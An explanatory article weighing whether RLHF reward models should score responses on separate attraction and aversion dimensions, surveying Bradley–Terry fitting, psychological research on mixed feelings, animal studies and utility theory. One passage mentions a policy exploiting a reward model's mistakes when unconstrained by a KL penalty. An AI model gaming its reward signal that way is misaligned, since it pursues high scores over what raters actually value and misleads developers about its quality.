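# Separate dimensions for approach and avoidance in learned reward models

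## What approach, avoidance and a learned reward score are

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's response to a prompt by predicting how much people will like it. Developers fit the model to human judgements and then use its scores to train chatbots, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Standard reward models give each response a single number.

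Psychologists who study motivation often work with two quantities instead of one. Approach motivation is the tendency to move toward or seek something attractive. Avoidance motivation is the tendency to move away from or prevent something repellent or threatening. If the two can rise and fall separately, as a good deal of psychological evidence suggests, a single number may combine reactions that have little in common. A reward model with two outputs, an attraction score and an aversion score, might separate them. Few researchers have tried this directly on language models, so much of the case for and against it rests on related research.

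### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF suits tasks that have no answer key. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. A reader can't mark either poem correct, as they could the name of a president, but can still say which is better. RLHF collects such preferences, fits a reward model to them, and optimises a policy against that model. A policy is the AI model in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) traces this three-step method to research on summarising text, which extended reward modelling from the control of physical agents to language.

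In the first step, people see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. By then, the language model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate answers that humans wrote. Developers then switch to comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their survey includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking for more recent information. The rater preferred the second answer. The preference label doesn't show whether the rater liked the second answer's care or disliked the first answer for being out of date.

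In the second step, engineers fit the reward model. They typically take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and attach a "head" that converts the model's internal summary of the prompt and response into one number. For the language model LLaMA 7B, that summary is a list of 4,096 numbers, according to Liu and colleagues. The simplest head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The reduction to one dimension happens only in the head and is a design choice. The layers underneath may well carry information about why people like or dislike a response.

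A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to people's choices. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any difference into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. To fit the model, engineers adjust its parameters so that it assigns high probability to the choices people actually made, which means lowering the average over all comparisons of

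loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, the loss for that comparison is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes its score up and the other one down. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every response's score would change nothing. The scores rank responses to a prompt, but they have no natural zero point that separates good responses from bad ones.

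In the third step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Liu and colleagues give the usual objective, which the policy should make as large as possible on average over prompts:

expected reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from before this step. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, a policy trained only to raise its score can drift into outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and derive an implicit reward from the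 language model's own probabilities, but this reward is still one number per response.

### Two responses with the same score

Suppose a patient waiting to see a specialist asks a chatbot what their scan report means. Response A explains it frankly, including the chance that the growth is malignant. Response B politely says that the doctor will go through the results at the appointment, which is harmless but tells the patient almost nothing. A rater who imagines being the patient wants very much to read A and also dreads it.

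The attraction score a measures how strongly a response draws a person, and the aversion score v measures how strongly it repels them. Both scores are zero or higher. The trade-off weight w is how much one unit of aversion counts against one unit of attraction when the person chooses, so the net value is u = a − w v. The figures below are invented and use w = 1.

| Response | Attraction (a) | Aversion (v) | Net value (u) | Rater's reaction |
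| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, the frank explanation | 8 | 7 | 1 | torn |
| B, the polite deferral | 1 | 0 | 1 | cold |

With net value as the score, the Bradley–Terry probability is σ(1 − 1) = σ(0), or 50%. That may be exactly right as a prediction. If raters really do split evenly between A and B, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, and a reward model that learns to tie them has done its job. As a description of the rater it leaves out nearly everything. The reaction to A is ambivalence, strong attraction and strong aversion to the same thing at once. The reaction to B is indifference, little of either. (An even split could also come from two camps, one sure of A and the other sure of B, and the tied scores would look the same in that case too.)

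At the optimum of the objective above, the probability of each response equals its probability under the reference model times a factor that depends only on its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Because A and B have the same reward, they get the same factor, and the trained policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference model does.

A developer, though, would want to treat them differently. If gentler wording reduced A's aversion from 7 to 3 and left its attraction at 8, its net value would rise to 5 and its predicted chance of beating B would go from 50% to 98%. B has no aversion to remove, so it needs content worth reading. A developer who saw only the net score of 1 for each couldn't tell which change to try.

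Commenters on the forum LessWrong made the same complaint about single numbers under *emotional regulation part ii research summary*, a post about how people manage their feelings. One reader did not see what approach and avoidance added to the distinction between positive and negative emotion, but suggested that one dimension is too few if a person can feel intensely ambivalent. Another commenter answered that brains have separate hardware for approach and avoidance, so expressing utility as one number loses information about human values. People who see both benefits and costs in a situation, the commenter wrote, "usually experience conflict, not neutrality or indifference". This is how the rater reacts to A, and a single number does not distinguish it from the reaction to B.

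Unlike most of the machine-learning literature, the comment is about approach and avoidance themselves. However, its only support is an evolutionary story, without data, that separate systems for seeking good things and escaping bad ones would be easier to evolve first than a system for weighing the two. According to a further reply in the thread, positive and negative can be treated as coordinates in a two-dimensional space, but the space is not a full square because an extreme of one tends to suppress the other. If that is correct, responses like A, which are high on both, will be less common than they appear when the numbers are chosen freely.

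*A Simple Two-Axis Model of Subjective States*, another LessWrong post, makes a similar argument about joy and suffering. A good conversation can be worth having despite a headache, and can also be absorbing enough to make the headache hurt less. The post acknowledges that joy and suffering can be collapsed onto one line, but argues that this loses detail. This is more an analogy than independent evidence, since joy and suffering are feelings, while attraction and aversion are tendencies to act, and someone can enjoy a picture of a kitten without being moved to do anything about it.

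Lambert, who works in the field, reaches a similar conclusion, that modelling preferences at best "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function". The habit dates back at least to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which Lambert quotes on acting "to obtain a good or avoid an evil", and Bentham later proposed putting everything in life on one scale. Reinforcement learning took its notion of reward from the study of animal behaviour, where a reward is a measure of how good an action is. Lambert's objection is much wider than approach and avoidance, however. Preferences shift as a rater works through many examples and depend on how the screen presents the options, and a second output would not fix either problem.

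### Recording, modelling and training

"Use two numbers" can mean at least three things, and the arguments for them differ.

The first is to have raters record separately how strongly a response attracts them and how strongly it repels them, instead of only picking the response they prefer. This could help even a developer who then fits an ordinary scalar reward model. For instance, the developer could send ambivalent cases like A to additional raters, or to someone who rewrites the response.

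Modelling two scores goes further than recording them, because it requires a reward model that predicts a and v for responses no rater has seen. Such a model could be useful for diagnosis alone, with the developer still computing u and training the policy on that. Modelling could fail even where recording succeeded, for example if raters report aversion reliably but a model cannot predict it from the text of a response. Adding a second output also does not guarantee a second kind of information, because ordinary choices may not contain enough to determine two scores.

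Training on two signals is a further step, in which the learning algorithm itself treats attraction and aversion differently, perhaps by maximizing attraction while keeping aversion under a limit. This might bring no benefit even when the two scores are accurate. An algorithm with separate channels for reward and punishment might also learn better in some environment where no human judged anything, but that result would not help answer the question about raters.

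Some existing work collects more information than its models represent. *MAVRL* (2026) learns a reward function from demonstrations, pairwise preferences, ratings, and "stop" signals that interrupt an agent. In its grid-world examples, where an agent moves between squares on a simple simulated map, each type of feedback left a different gap. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's path but left large areas undetermined. Ratings reliably identified the goal but gave little information about its surroundings. Stop signals clearly marked unsafe or low-reward regions but gave little guidance beyond what to avoid. Combining all the feedback types recovered the true reward with high fidelity.

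Stop signals look much like avoidance. The experiment supports recording different kinds of judgement, but it is not evidence for two scores. The environment had one true reward function by construction and the method estimated one, so the experiment could not have shown that people have two. It does show that a signal about what to avoid can be informative without settling what to seek, even when a single number is the right model of the underlying value.

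### The rater's motives and the AI's

Attraction and aversion here are those of the person judging the response. A policy can learn to avoid responses with high aversion scores without fearing anything, and this avoidance is not evidence of fear. A reward model of human raters also does not predict any motives an AI system may have.

Researchers also study motivation in language models, and the shared vocabulary makes this easy to confuse with the motivation of human raters. In one experiment in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models saw two tasks, chose one and briefly justified the choice, across 1,500 randomly sampled pairs. The experimenters stopped the output just before the model started on the task, so that only the choice counted. In a separate experiment, models carried out single tasks and then reported on their own motivation, and another language model graded the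 work on seven dimensions, including effort and attention to detail. These experiments examine what a model picks, reports and does, not whether a human rater chose response B because it was appealing or because response A was frightening.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness are a different pair

Helpfulness and harmlessness, two criteria already familiar to AI developers, resemble attraction and aversion. *Preference learning in shades of gray* credits Anthropic's work on helpful and harmless assistants with extending RLHF to several objectives at once. If helpfulness is what attracts people and harm is what repels them, then the two-output reward model has existed for years.

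Helpfulness and harmlessness are standards for a response and its consequences, including consequences for people who never read it, whereas attraction and aversion are one reader's reactions. A response can therefore do well on one pair and badly on the other. A worried parent who asks how to lower a child's fever and gets four paragraphs of disclaimers may find the answer repellent, though it is about as safe as an answer can be. A crash diet that promises ten kilos in two weeks is harmful but very attractive to many of the people who ask for one. Flattery attracts people without helping them. The frank reading of the scan report may be the most helpful answer available, and it wrongs nobody, yet its aversion score is 7.

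The two pairs will often agree, since people tend to want useful answers and to recoil from some dangerous ones. Because of this overlap, experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness are somewhat relevant here. They can show whether a reward model can learn two separate scores and whether a policy can be trained on both, but not that either score tracks attraction or aversion. To establish that, researchers have to ask or observe the raters and check that an answer like the four paragraphs of disclaimers is scored as both harmless and aversive.

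## Establishing whether approach and avoidance vary independently in people

Psychologists who call positive and negative reactions "separate" can mean four different things. Some are talking about personality, and mean that people who are unusually eager for rewards are no more and no less sensitive to threats than anyone else. Some mean that a person can feel drawn and repelled at the same moment. Others are talking about the brain, where different circuits may respond to good things and to bad ones. And some are making a statistical claim, that the two reactions are independent, so that knowing the strength of one gives no information about the other. In that case the correlation between them is zero. (A correlation runs from −1, where one quantity falls in exact step as the other rises, to 1, where they rise together.)

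Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others. Approach and avoidance might have separate brain circuits that inhibit each other so strongly that people rarely feel drawn and repelled at the same time. Eagerness and anxiety might be unrelated as personality traits even if everyone felt only one of them at a time. A two-output reward model requires that people can, at least sometimes, have both reactions to the same response, but it doesn't require the reactions to be independent. Doctors record both height and weight, for example, even though the two are strongly correlated.

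### Reward and threat sensitivity as traits

The personality claim goes back to Jeffrey Gray, a British psychologist who worked largely from experiments with rats and anti-anxiety drugs. He proposed that a behavioural activation system responds to signals of reward and drives the animal toward them. A behavioural inhibition system responds to novelty, the loss of an expected reward and signals of punishment by halting the animal's current behaviour and raising its alertness. People differ in how reactive each system is, and Gray attributed impulsive and anxious temperaments to these differences. Psychologists now call this reinforcement sensitivity theory.

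Gray and Neil McNaughton revised the theory in 2000. A third system, for fight, flight and freezing, now handles threats that an animal only wants to escape. The inhibition system handles conflict, especially when the same thing both attracts and threatens. Under the revised theory, a rater who both longs and dreads to read the frank scan report would engage the inhibition system, but a rater who just wants to close the window would not.

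In 1994, Charles Carver and Teri White published a widely used questionnaire based on the original version of Jeffrey Gray's theory. People rate their agreement with 20 statements. Seven concern inhibition, including worry about mistakes and feeling hurt by criticism. The other 13 concern activation and form three scales: Drive (persistence in pursuing goals), Fun Seeking and Reward Responsiveness. Among more than 700 students, inhibition scores correlated slightly negatively with Drive and Fun Seeking (about −.1) and positively with Reward Responsiveness (about .3).

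If eagerness and anxiety were two ends of one trait, all three correlations should have been strongly negative. They are near zero or positive, which supports fairly well the claim that the two are separate traits. But Carver and White wrote their inhibition items before the theory was revised, and the items mix anxiety with fear. The results also concern differences between people, so they don't show whether any one person has both reactions to the same thing.

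Goals show a different pattern from traits. *Challenge and Threat* (Uphill, Rossato and colleagues, 2019), a review of how athletes respond to stress, cites a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of .4 between goals of doing better than others and goals of not doing worse than them. The two kinds of goal therefore tend to rise together rather than vary independently, perhaps because they are sometimes the same goal described in opposite ways.

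### The evaluative space model

In 1994 John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson proposed the evaluative space model, which puts positive and negative reactions to the same thing on separate axes. A person's overall reaction is then a point on a plane instead of a position on a line. Indifference is near the origin, and ambivalence is in the far corner, where both values are high. The axes correspond closely to the attraction score a and the aversion score v, because in this model positivity fosters approach and negativity fosters avoidance.

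On a plane, one of positivity and negativity can rise as the other falls, which is the only kind of change a single line allows. One can also change while the other stays constant, or both can rise or fall together. The model also includes two asymmetries. The *positivity offset* means that positivity is slightly stronger than negativity when there is almost nothing to react to, which would make an animal explore an unfamiliar but harmless place instead of staying where it is. The *negativity bias* means that negativity rises more steeply than positivity as a stimulus gets stronger.

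Suppose that something has good and bad aspects of equal strength s, and that, using invented numbers, positivity is 1 + s and negativity is 1.5s. The net reaction is +1 at s = 0, 0 at s = 2, and −1 at s = 4, so it changes from attraction to repulsion as the good and bad aspects strengthen equally.

Uphill and colleagues use the model to criticise how sports psychologists measure challenge and threat. Researchers often ask athletes to rate the demands of a contest and their own resources, then keep only the ratio or the difference. An athlete who rates both at 6 out of 7 then looks the same as one who rates both at 1. This is the same problem as with the torn rater and the cold rater.

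Cacioppo and Berntson did not expect people to be ambivalent often. If feelings exist to guide action, strong attraction and strong aversion together are a poor guide, so they considered the combination unpleasant, unstable and usually brief. This is plausible, but it makes their model hard to refute, because the model fits data in which people feel one thing at a time as well as data in which they occasionally feel both.

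### The case for a single dimension

From the 1960s onward, researchers who asked people how happy and how sad they were often found that one answer barely predicted the other. Many concluded that positive and negative feelings were independent. In the 1990s several psychologists argued that the apparent independence came from error in the ratings, the form of the questions and the choice of words.

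The argument about error comes from Donald Green, Susan Goldman and Peter Salovey. In 1993 they measured the same feelings with several question formats and used the overlap among the formats to estimate how the underlying feelings were related. In one of their studies, the observed correlation between happiness and sadness was −.25. The estimated correlation between the feelings themselves was −.84, as Feldman Barrett and Russell (1998) recount in *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect*. Feldman Barrett and Russell used the same design with 129 people and estimated a correlation of −.92 between pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

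Random error in the ratings can shrink a correlation that much. Suppose the true correlation is −.84 and each feeling has a variance (a measure of how much it differs from person to person) of 1. Suppose also that misread questions and careless ticks add random error with a variance of 0.86 to each rating. Each rating's total variance rises to 1.86, but the covariance stays at −0.84 because the errors are unrelated to each other. The observed correlation is therefore −0.84 / 1.86, or −.45. Each scale has a reliability of 1/1.86, or 54%, and when two scales are equally reliable, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by their reliability.

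People also differ in how they use rating scales. Some tick high on everything and others tick low. Give this habit a variance of 0.30. Because it pushes both ratings in the same direction, it adds 0.30 to the covariance as well:

observed correlation = (−0.84 + 0.30) / (1 + 0.86 + 0.30) = −0.54 / 2.16 = −.25.

The error figures were invented to match Green, Goldman and Salovey's result, so they are not evidence that the actual error was this large. They do show that measurements of nearly opposite feelings can correlate only weakly.

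Russell and Carroll (1999), who wrote the main defence of the one-dimensional view, pointed out that the expected correlation between perfect opposites depends on the response format, even when nobody makes a mistake in answering. Suppose that each person's feeling is a single number z, positive for happy and negative for sad, and that z is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the happiness and sadness scales both start at "none", the happiness scale records z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and the sadness scale records the size of z when z is negative and 0 otherwise. On a graph of happiness against sadness, everyone then falls on one of the two axes, forming an L shape.

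The average score on each scale is then 0.3989 and the variance is 0.3408. Since at least one of a person's two scores is always zero, their product is always zero, and the covariance is 0 − 0.3989², or −0.1592. Dividing by the variance gives

expected correlation = −0.1592 / 0.3408 = −.467.

Nobody in this example feels happy and sad at the same time, yet the correlation is weaker than −.5. Yik (2007), in *Culture gender and the bipolarity of momentary affect*, therefore uses the working rule that observed correlations anywhere between −.47 and −1 are consistent with opposites. The exact figure depends on the share of people who score zero on each scale, and Barchard and Russell (2020) give a correction based on those shares.

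The choice of words on questionnaires also helps explain why positive and negative feelings can look independent. Feelings differ in activation, from sleepy to highly aroused, as well as in pleasantness. The PANAS, a standard questionnaire, measures "positive affect" with states that are both pleasant and activated, such as enthusiasm, and "negative affect" with states that are unpleasant and activated, such as nervousness. If pleasantness (x) and activation (y) are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, then the positive scale, x + y, and the negative scale, −x + y, have a covariance of −1 + 1 = 0. The two scales look independent even though the calculation treats pleasant and unpleasant as perfect opposites.

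By 1999 the two camps nearly agreed. Tellegen, Watson and Clark (1999), in *On the Dimensional and Hierarchical Structure of Affect*, accepted that happiness and sadness form a largely bipolar pair, but maintained that activated positive and negative feelings are relatively independent. Russell and Carroll welcomed the agreement in *The Phoenix of Bipolarity* (1999), a reply to Watson and Tellegen, but noted that even the activated scales correlate between −.43 and −.58 after correction for measurement error.

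This agreement is weaker evidence against independent approach and avoidance than it first appears. Both camps treat happy and sad, or pleasant and unpleasant, as opposites, but the feelings closest to wanting something and fearing it are enthusiasm and nervousness, which neither camp regards as opposites. Russell and Carroll also limited their claim to what people report, and allowed that the underlying biology might have separate mechanisms for activated positive and activated negative feeling.

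### People who report feeling both

Asking people directly might show whether they feel two things at once, which a correlation cannot. In *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001) used the strictest question format their opponents had devised. Participants first answer yes or no to "Do you feel happy?", and only those who say yes rate how happy they are. They answer about sadness in the same way. In earlier work by Carroll and Russell, only 11% of people had said yes to both questions.

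Larsen and colleagues asked people the questions on occasions that seemed likely to be bittersweet, and compared their answers with those of different people on more ordinary occasions. The first study used the film *Life Is Beautiful*, a comedy about a father protecting his son in a concentration camp.

| Occasion | People surveyed | Felt both happy and sad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entering the cinema | 70 | 10% |
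| Leaving the cinema | 107 | 44% |
| Typical day, first-year students | 92 | 16% |
| Moving out of their dormitories | 100 | 54% |
| Typical day, students at another university | 49 | 20% |
| Graduation day | 66 | 50% |

Careless answering, or a tendency to say yes to everything when emotional, is a poor explanation for the reports of mixed feelings. The questionnaires also asked about other opposites, such as calm and tense, and people on the bittersweet occasions were no more likely to say yes to both feelings in those pairs. On moving day they were less likely than on a typical day to report being both relaxed and stressed.

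The exact percentages are less certain because they depended on the order of the questions. After the film, 54% reported both feelings when asked about sadness first, compared with 35% when asked about happiness first. On graduation day, more people reported both when asked about happiness first. Graduates answered a separate question about feeling "bittersweet" differently from other students, but moving day made no difference to the answers, perhaps because many first-year students didn't know the word.

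After the film, happiness and sadness had a correlation of −.43, close to the −.467 that Russell and Carroll derived for perfect opposites, yet 44% of that audience said they felt both. A correlation of about this size can therefore come from a population in which nobody has mixed feelings or from one in which nearly half do. To tell these apart, researchers have to count how many people score above zero on both scales.

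People who report both happiness and sadness might also be switching quickly between them. *Further evidence for mixed emotions* (2011) tested this by having people report the two feelings continuously while they watched a film clip. They reported more simultaneous happiness and sadness during a bittersweet clip than during a control clip. This makes switching less likely to be the full explanation, although people can't report changes faster than they notice them. In *Children's Understanding and Experience of Mixed Emotions*, children aged 5 to 12 watched a father and daughter's farewell in an animated film, and the older children were more likely to report mixed feelings. Either the feelings or the ability to recognise them must develop during those years.

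These experiments are weaker evidence that both feelings can be intense at once. On graduation day, happiness averaged 5.1 out of 7 and sadness averaged 2.1. In 1986 Ed Diener and Asghar Iran-Nejad had people rate their emotions during emotional moments over six weeks, and found that positive and negative feelings often occurred together at moderate levels but excluded each other at high ones. The LessWrong thread on ambivalence suggested the same pattern, a plane with no points in the corner where both feelings are high. Under Russell and Carroll's model, the moderate overlap could have other explanations, including ambiguous rating scales. If the pattern is real, a response with an attraction of 8 and an aversion of 7 would be unusual.

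### Whether sad is the opposite of happy

Rafaeli and Revelle (2006), in *A premature consensus*, made a different objection to the one-dimensional view. If sad is the opposite of happy, no other mood word should have a stronger negative correlation with happy. They gave 3,896 students a questionnaire with about 70 mood words. Happy and sad correlated at only −.23, and 15 other words had stronger negative correlations with happy. Comparing correlations within one questionnaire avoids some of the difficulty of interpreting the absolute size of a correlation.

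Rafaeli and Revelle then placed the words on a two-dimensional map using factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlations. On such a map, opposites should be 180 degrees apart and unrelated words 90 degrees apart. Happy and sad were 120 degrees apart, and the words most nearly opposite to happy included "sleepy" and "drowsy". When they combined several words for each feeling and corrected for error, the correlation between happiness and sadness was −.36.

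That is far from Green, Goldman and Salovey's −.84, and part of the gap may come from method. Rafaeli and Revelle's students answered every item on the same four-point scale, so the correction could not easily remove a habit of ticking high or low throughout. Most students also reported little or no sadness, which weakens correlations in the way Russell and Carroll described. Rafaeli and Revelle ran simulations to show that factor analysis recovers the right structure even with such skewed data. *Testing bipolarity*, a more recent paper, argues that ordinary correlations, and factor analyses based on them, cannot test whether two variables are opposites.

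Their experiments avoid some of these problems by changing people's moods. In two experiments with about 160 students each, people watched nine minutes of a comedy, a horror film, a nature film or a documentary about the liberation of concentration camps. The comedy and the documentary moved happiness and sadness in opposite directions. In one experiment, the horror film lowered happiness without changing sadness, compared with the nature film. In the other, it lowered sadness without raising happiness.

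The first result fits a single dimension quite well. Someone who goes from cheerful to neutral loses happiness and gains no sadness, because the sadness scale is at zero in both states. Similarly, the drop in sadness without a rise in happiness could be a move from gloomy to neutral. Explaining both experiments this way at once is harder, but the films are less decisive evidence than Larsen and colleagues' counts of people who said yes to both questions.

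### Appetitive and aversive systems in the brain

People can feel happy or sad without wanting to do anything. Animal experiments come closer to measuring approach and avoidance themselves. In Neal Miller's classic studies, rats in a runway that offered both food and electric shock went back and forth before finally approaching or retreating. Larsen and colleagues also describe an experiment in which rats that tasted a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine rapidly alternated between the facial movements of eating and of rejection. Both tendencies were evidently active, although the rats acted on only one at a time.

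In *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, Burton and Balleine (2022) review evidence that the two systems inhibit each other. In one kind of experiment, an animal learns that a tone predicts shock, and then experimenters pair the tone with food. The new training strongly weakens the old response, whereas if the systems had no connection, the animal should keep that response and add a new one. The new training also weakens the old response when food comes first and shock second.

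Other experiments use blocking, in which an animal that already has one cue predicting an outcome learns little about a second cue presented alongside it. A cue for water can block learning about food, which suggests that both rewards engage a common appetitive system. A cue that predicts the absence of expected food can block learning about shock, and rats will learn to escape from such a cue. The loss of a reward therefore seems to engage the same system as pain. A cue that predicts the absence of shock can also block learning about food.

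Inhibition between approach and avoidance supports the claim that they use different brain systems, because inhibition takes two systems. But it undermines the claim that they are independent, because activity in one system tends to reduce activity in the other, which should produce a negative correlation. Burton and Balleine are cautious about the overall architecture. In their view, some data fit a single continuum, some fit two opposed systems, and some fit a network of several processes.

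People also have to choose a single action when incentives conflict. In *Humans Integrate Monetary and Liquid Incentives to Motivate Cognitive Task Performance* (2016), Yee, Krug and colleagues had 39 people sort letters and numbers for money. A squirt of apple juice, a tasteless liquid or salt water in the mouth signalled that they had earned it. Juice and money combined to improve performance. Salt water counteracted the effect of money mainly when the sum at stake was low, particularly among people who tended to stop responding.

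Yee and colleagues took such an interaction as evidence that people process pleasant and unpleasant incentives in distinct ways. The formula u = a − w v can also produce it if people stop trying once the net value falls below zero. Salt water then lowers the net value by the same amount on every trial but changes behaviour only when the money barely outweighs it. The result shows that people combine the two incentives, but not how many numbers they used to represent them beforehand.

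Brain imaging has a similar limitation. In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) scanned 58 people while delivering chocolate fluid or capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, into their mouths. Participants continuously rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. Of 48 brain regions chosen in advance, seven carried information about both pleasure and pain.

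Within those seven regions, Lee and colleagues trained one statistical model to predict valence (the rating with its plus or minus sign) and another to predict intensity (the rating without its sign). The two models relied on largely different locations. Both also predicted ratings better than chance in a separate group of 62 people, but the effects were small, with average correlations between predicted and actual ratings of .16 for intensity and .10 for valence.

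Valence and intensity are different quantities from attraction and aversion, so this result does not show that attraction and aversion have separate systems. If a person had an attraction score and an aversion score, valence would be roughly their difference and intensity roughly their sum. The study could not recover the two scores because participants gave one signed rating at each moment and could not report pleasure and pain together. Its finding that the brain distinguishes intensity from valence is still relevant, because a person who feels equally strong attraction and aversion has the same valence as a person who feels little of either, but a higher intensity.

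### Anger and relief

Anger is the standard example of an unpleasant emotion that doesn't usually lead to avoidance. Most people dislike being angry, but an angry person tends to confront whatever caused the anger. Fear is also unpleasant, but it tends to make people avoid its cause. In a 2009 review, Carver and Eddie Harmon-Jones gathered evidence that anger belongs with the approach system. For example, people with more reactive activation systems tend to report more anger.

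The difference appears even in reactions to single words. *10 years of BAWLing into affective and aesthetic processes in reading* (Jacobs, Võ and colleagues, 2015) discusses ratings of several thousand German words. *Schlag* (a blow or strike) has average scores of 2.8 for anger and 2.7 for fear, although anger tends to motivate approach and fear avoidance. A single rating for unpleasantness would hide that difference. *Rakete* (rocket) has almost equal scores for joy and anger. These scores are averages, though, so they may combine readers who felt one emotion with readers who felt the other.

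Neither behaviour nor a pleasantness rating is enough to assign approach and avoidance scores. Suppose a chatbot gives a condescending answer and the user spends the next ten minutes arguing with it. The user is approaching the answer without finding it attractive. A developer who counted continued conversation as attraction would wrongly give the answer a high score, and one who counted displeasure as avoidance would wrongly conclude that the user wanted to get away.

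Relief feels good, but it comes from escaping something bad, which may be why a cue for the absence of shock can act like a cue for food. A rater who is relieved that a response contains no alarming diagnosis may rate it as very pleasant, even though the judgement was mainly about avoidance.

### Separable rather than independent

Rafaeli and Revelle described happiness and sadness as "separable but not independent", and the wider evidence fits that description. Independence would require correlations near zero, but only some are. Approach and avoidance goals are positively correlated, reward and threat sensitivity have weak correlations of either sign, and momentary pleasant and unpleasant feelings are usually negatively correlated. Inhibition between appetitive and aversive systems is a reason to expect this negative correlation. Replication Index's *The Relationship between Positive Affect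 and Negative Affect* (2023), which introduces a handbook chapter with several small meta-analyses, also treats the correlation as varying rather than fixed.

Separability requires only that approach and avoidance sometimes fail to trade off. Larsen and colleagues found that happiness and sadness failed to trade off in about half of the people they surveyed on bittersweet occasions. According to Larsen and colleagues, Russell and Feldman Barrett, the strongest defenders of a single dimension, held that happiness and sadness exclude each other as overall emotional states, but accepted that a person's reaction to a particular thing can have separate positive and negative parts.

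A rater's judgement of a chatbot response is a reaction to a particular thing, so it is more like an attitude than a mood. Mixed attitudes are much less controversial than mixed moods. Many people report feeling both good and bad about legal abortion or affirmative action, and these people also tend to report tension and indecision. Moore and Martin (2022) point out that researchers study such reactions under many names, including ambivalence, mixed feelings and emotional complexity, which makes the evidence hard to assemble.

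A reward model should therefore allow attraction and aversion scores to correlate. Forcing them to be uncorrelated would impose a pattern that people do not show. A strong negative correlation would not prove the second score useless, because even at −.84, one score accounts for only 71% of the variation in the other.

Larsen and Hershfield (2021) note that the 2001 studies sought out situations in which mixed feelings seemed likely. On the ordinary occasions in those studies, between 10% and 20% of people reported feeling both happy and sad. Nobody has established the corresponding figure for raters reading chatbot responses, and it probably differs greatly between requests for a medical prognosis and requests for a recipe.

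## Deciding when a single score is enough

A rater who is both drawn to a response and repelled by it still has to pick one answer, and a policy has to produce one. A developer therefore needs a second score only if some decision depends on more than the weighted difference between attraction and aversion, and there are good reasons to think many decisions don't.

### One utility for any consistent chooser

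In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem that makes no assumptions about what motives people have. It concerns choices among gambles, such as a 70% chance of reading one response and a 30% chance of reading another. Write L ≽ M when a person considers gamble L at least as good as gamble M. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both if the person is indifferent.
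- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then for some probability p the person is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
- Independence: L ≽ M exactly when a mixture of L with any third gamble N is at least as good as a mixture of M with N in the same proportions.

A person who satisfies all four conditions chooses as if every outcome had a single number, its utility, and always takes the gamble with the highest average utility.

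The numbers come from a scale on which the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. Suppose the patient waiting for scan results would most like a gently worded full explanation and least like a false alarm. If the patient is indifferent between the frank explanation, response A, and a gamble with a 70% chance of the gentle version and a 30% chance of the false alarm, then A has a utility of 0.7. Continuity guarantees that such a percentage exists, and independence ensures that these percentages also predict choices among more complicated gambles. The patient may have arrived at 70% by weighing curiosity against dread, but predicting the patient's choices requires only the 0.7.

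In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on RLHF, Lambert says the field relies on this theorem to justify a scalar reward, and argues that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF. Unstable rater preferences are a real problem for the theorem, and so is intransitivity, which can appear when the choices are complex. Preferences with many dimensions are not a problem, because someone who always picks the response with the highest a − v has two motives and still satisfies all four axioms.

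The theorem also applies only loosely to reward models, because it assumes choices between gambles, which raters almost never make. It shows that one number per outcome is enough to describe a consistent person's preferences, but a reward model fitted to noisy comparisons may not learn those numbers.

### Motives that combine before a choice

Several theories of the brain also use a single number. Shenhav's *The affective gradient hypothesis* describes the standard view in psychology, taken from economics, that people combine what they know about an option into one estimate of its value, then choose the option with the highest estimate. Shenhav disputes that this value is separate from feeling, but still combines a person's feelings into an objective function that guides what they do next. Someone writing a grant application, for example, may be drawn by the thought of winning the money and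 repelled by the thought of missing the deadline, and both feelings contribute to that function.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, proposes a more specific mechanism in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023). He argues that a single brain signal, which he calls valence, determines whether each thought persists. If the thought of opening the window has positive valence, it persists and the person probably gets up. If it has negative valence, the brain discards it and comes up with another, partly at random. The contributions of many brain systems combine into this one quantity, just as many systems contribute to the activity of the motor neurons that control a muscle. The sequel, *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, describes valence as a function that assigns each thought a real number, roughly a weighted sum over the thought's parts.

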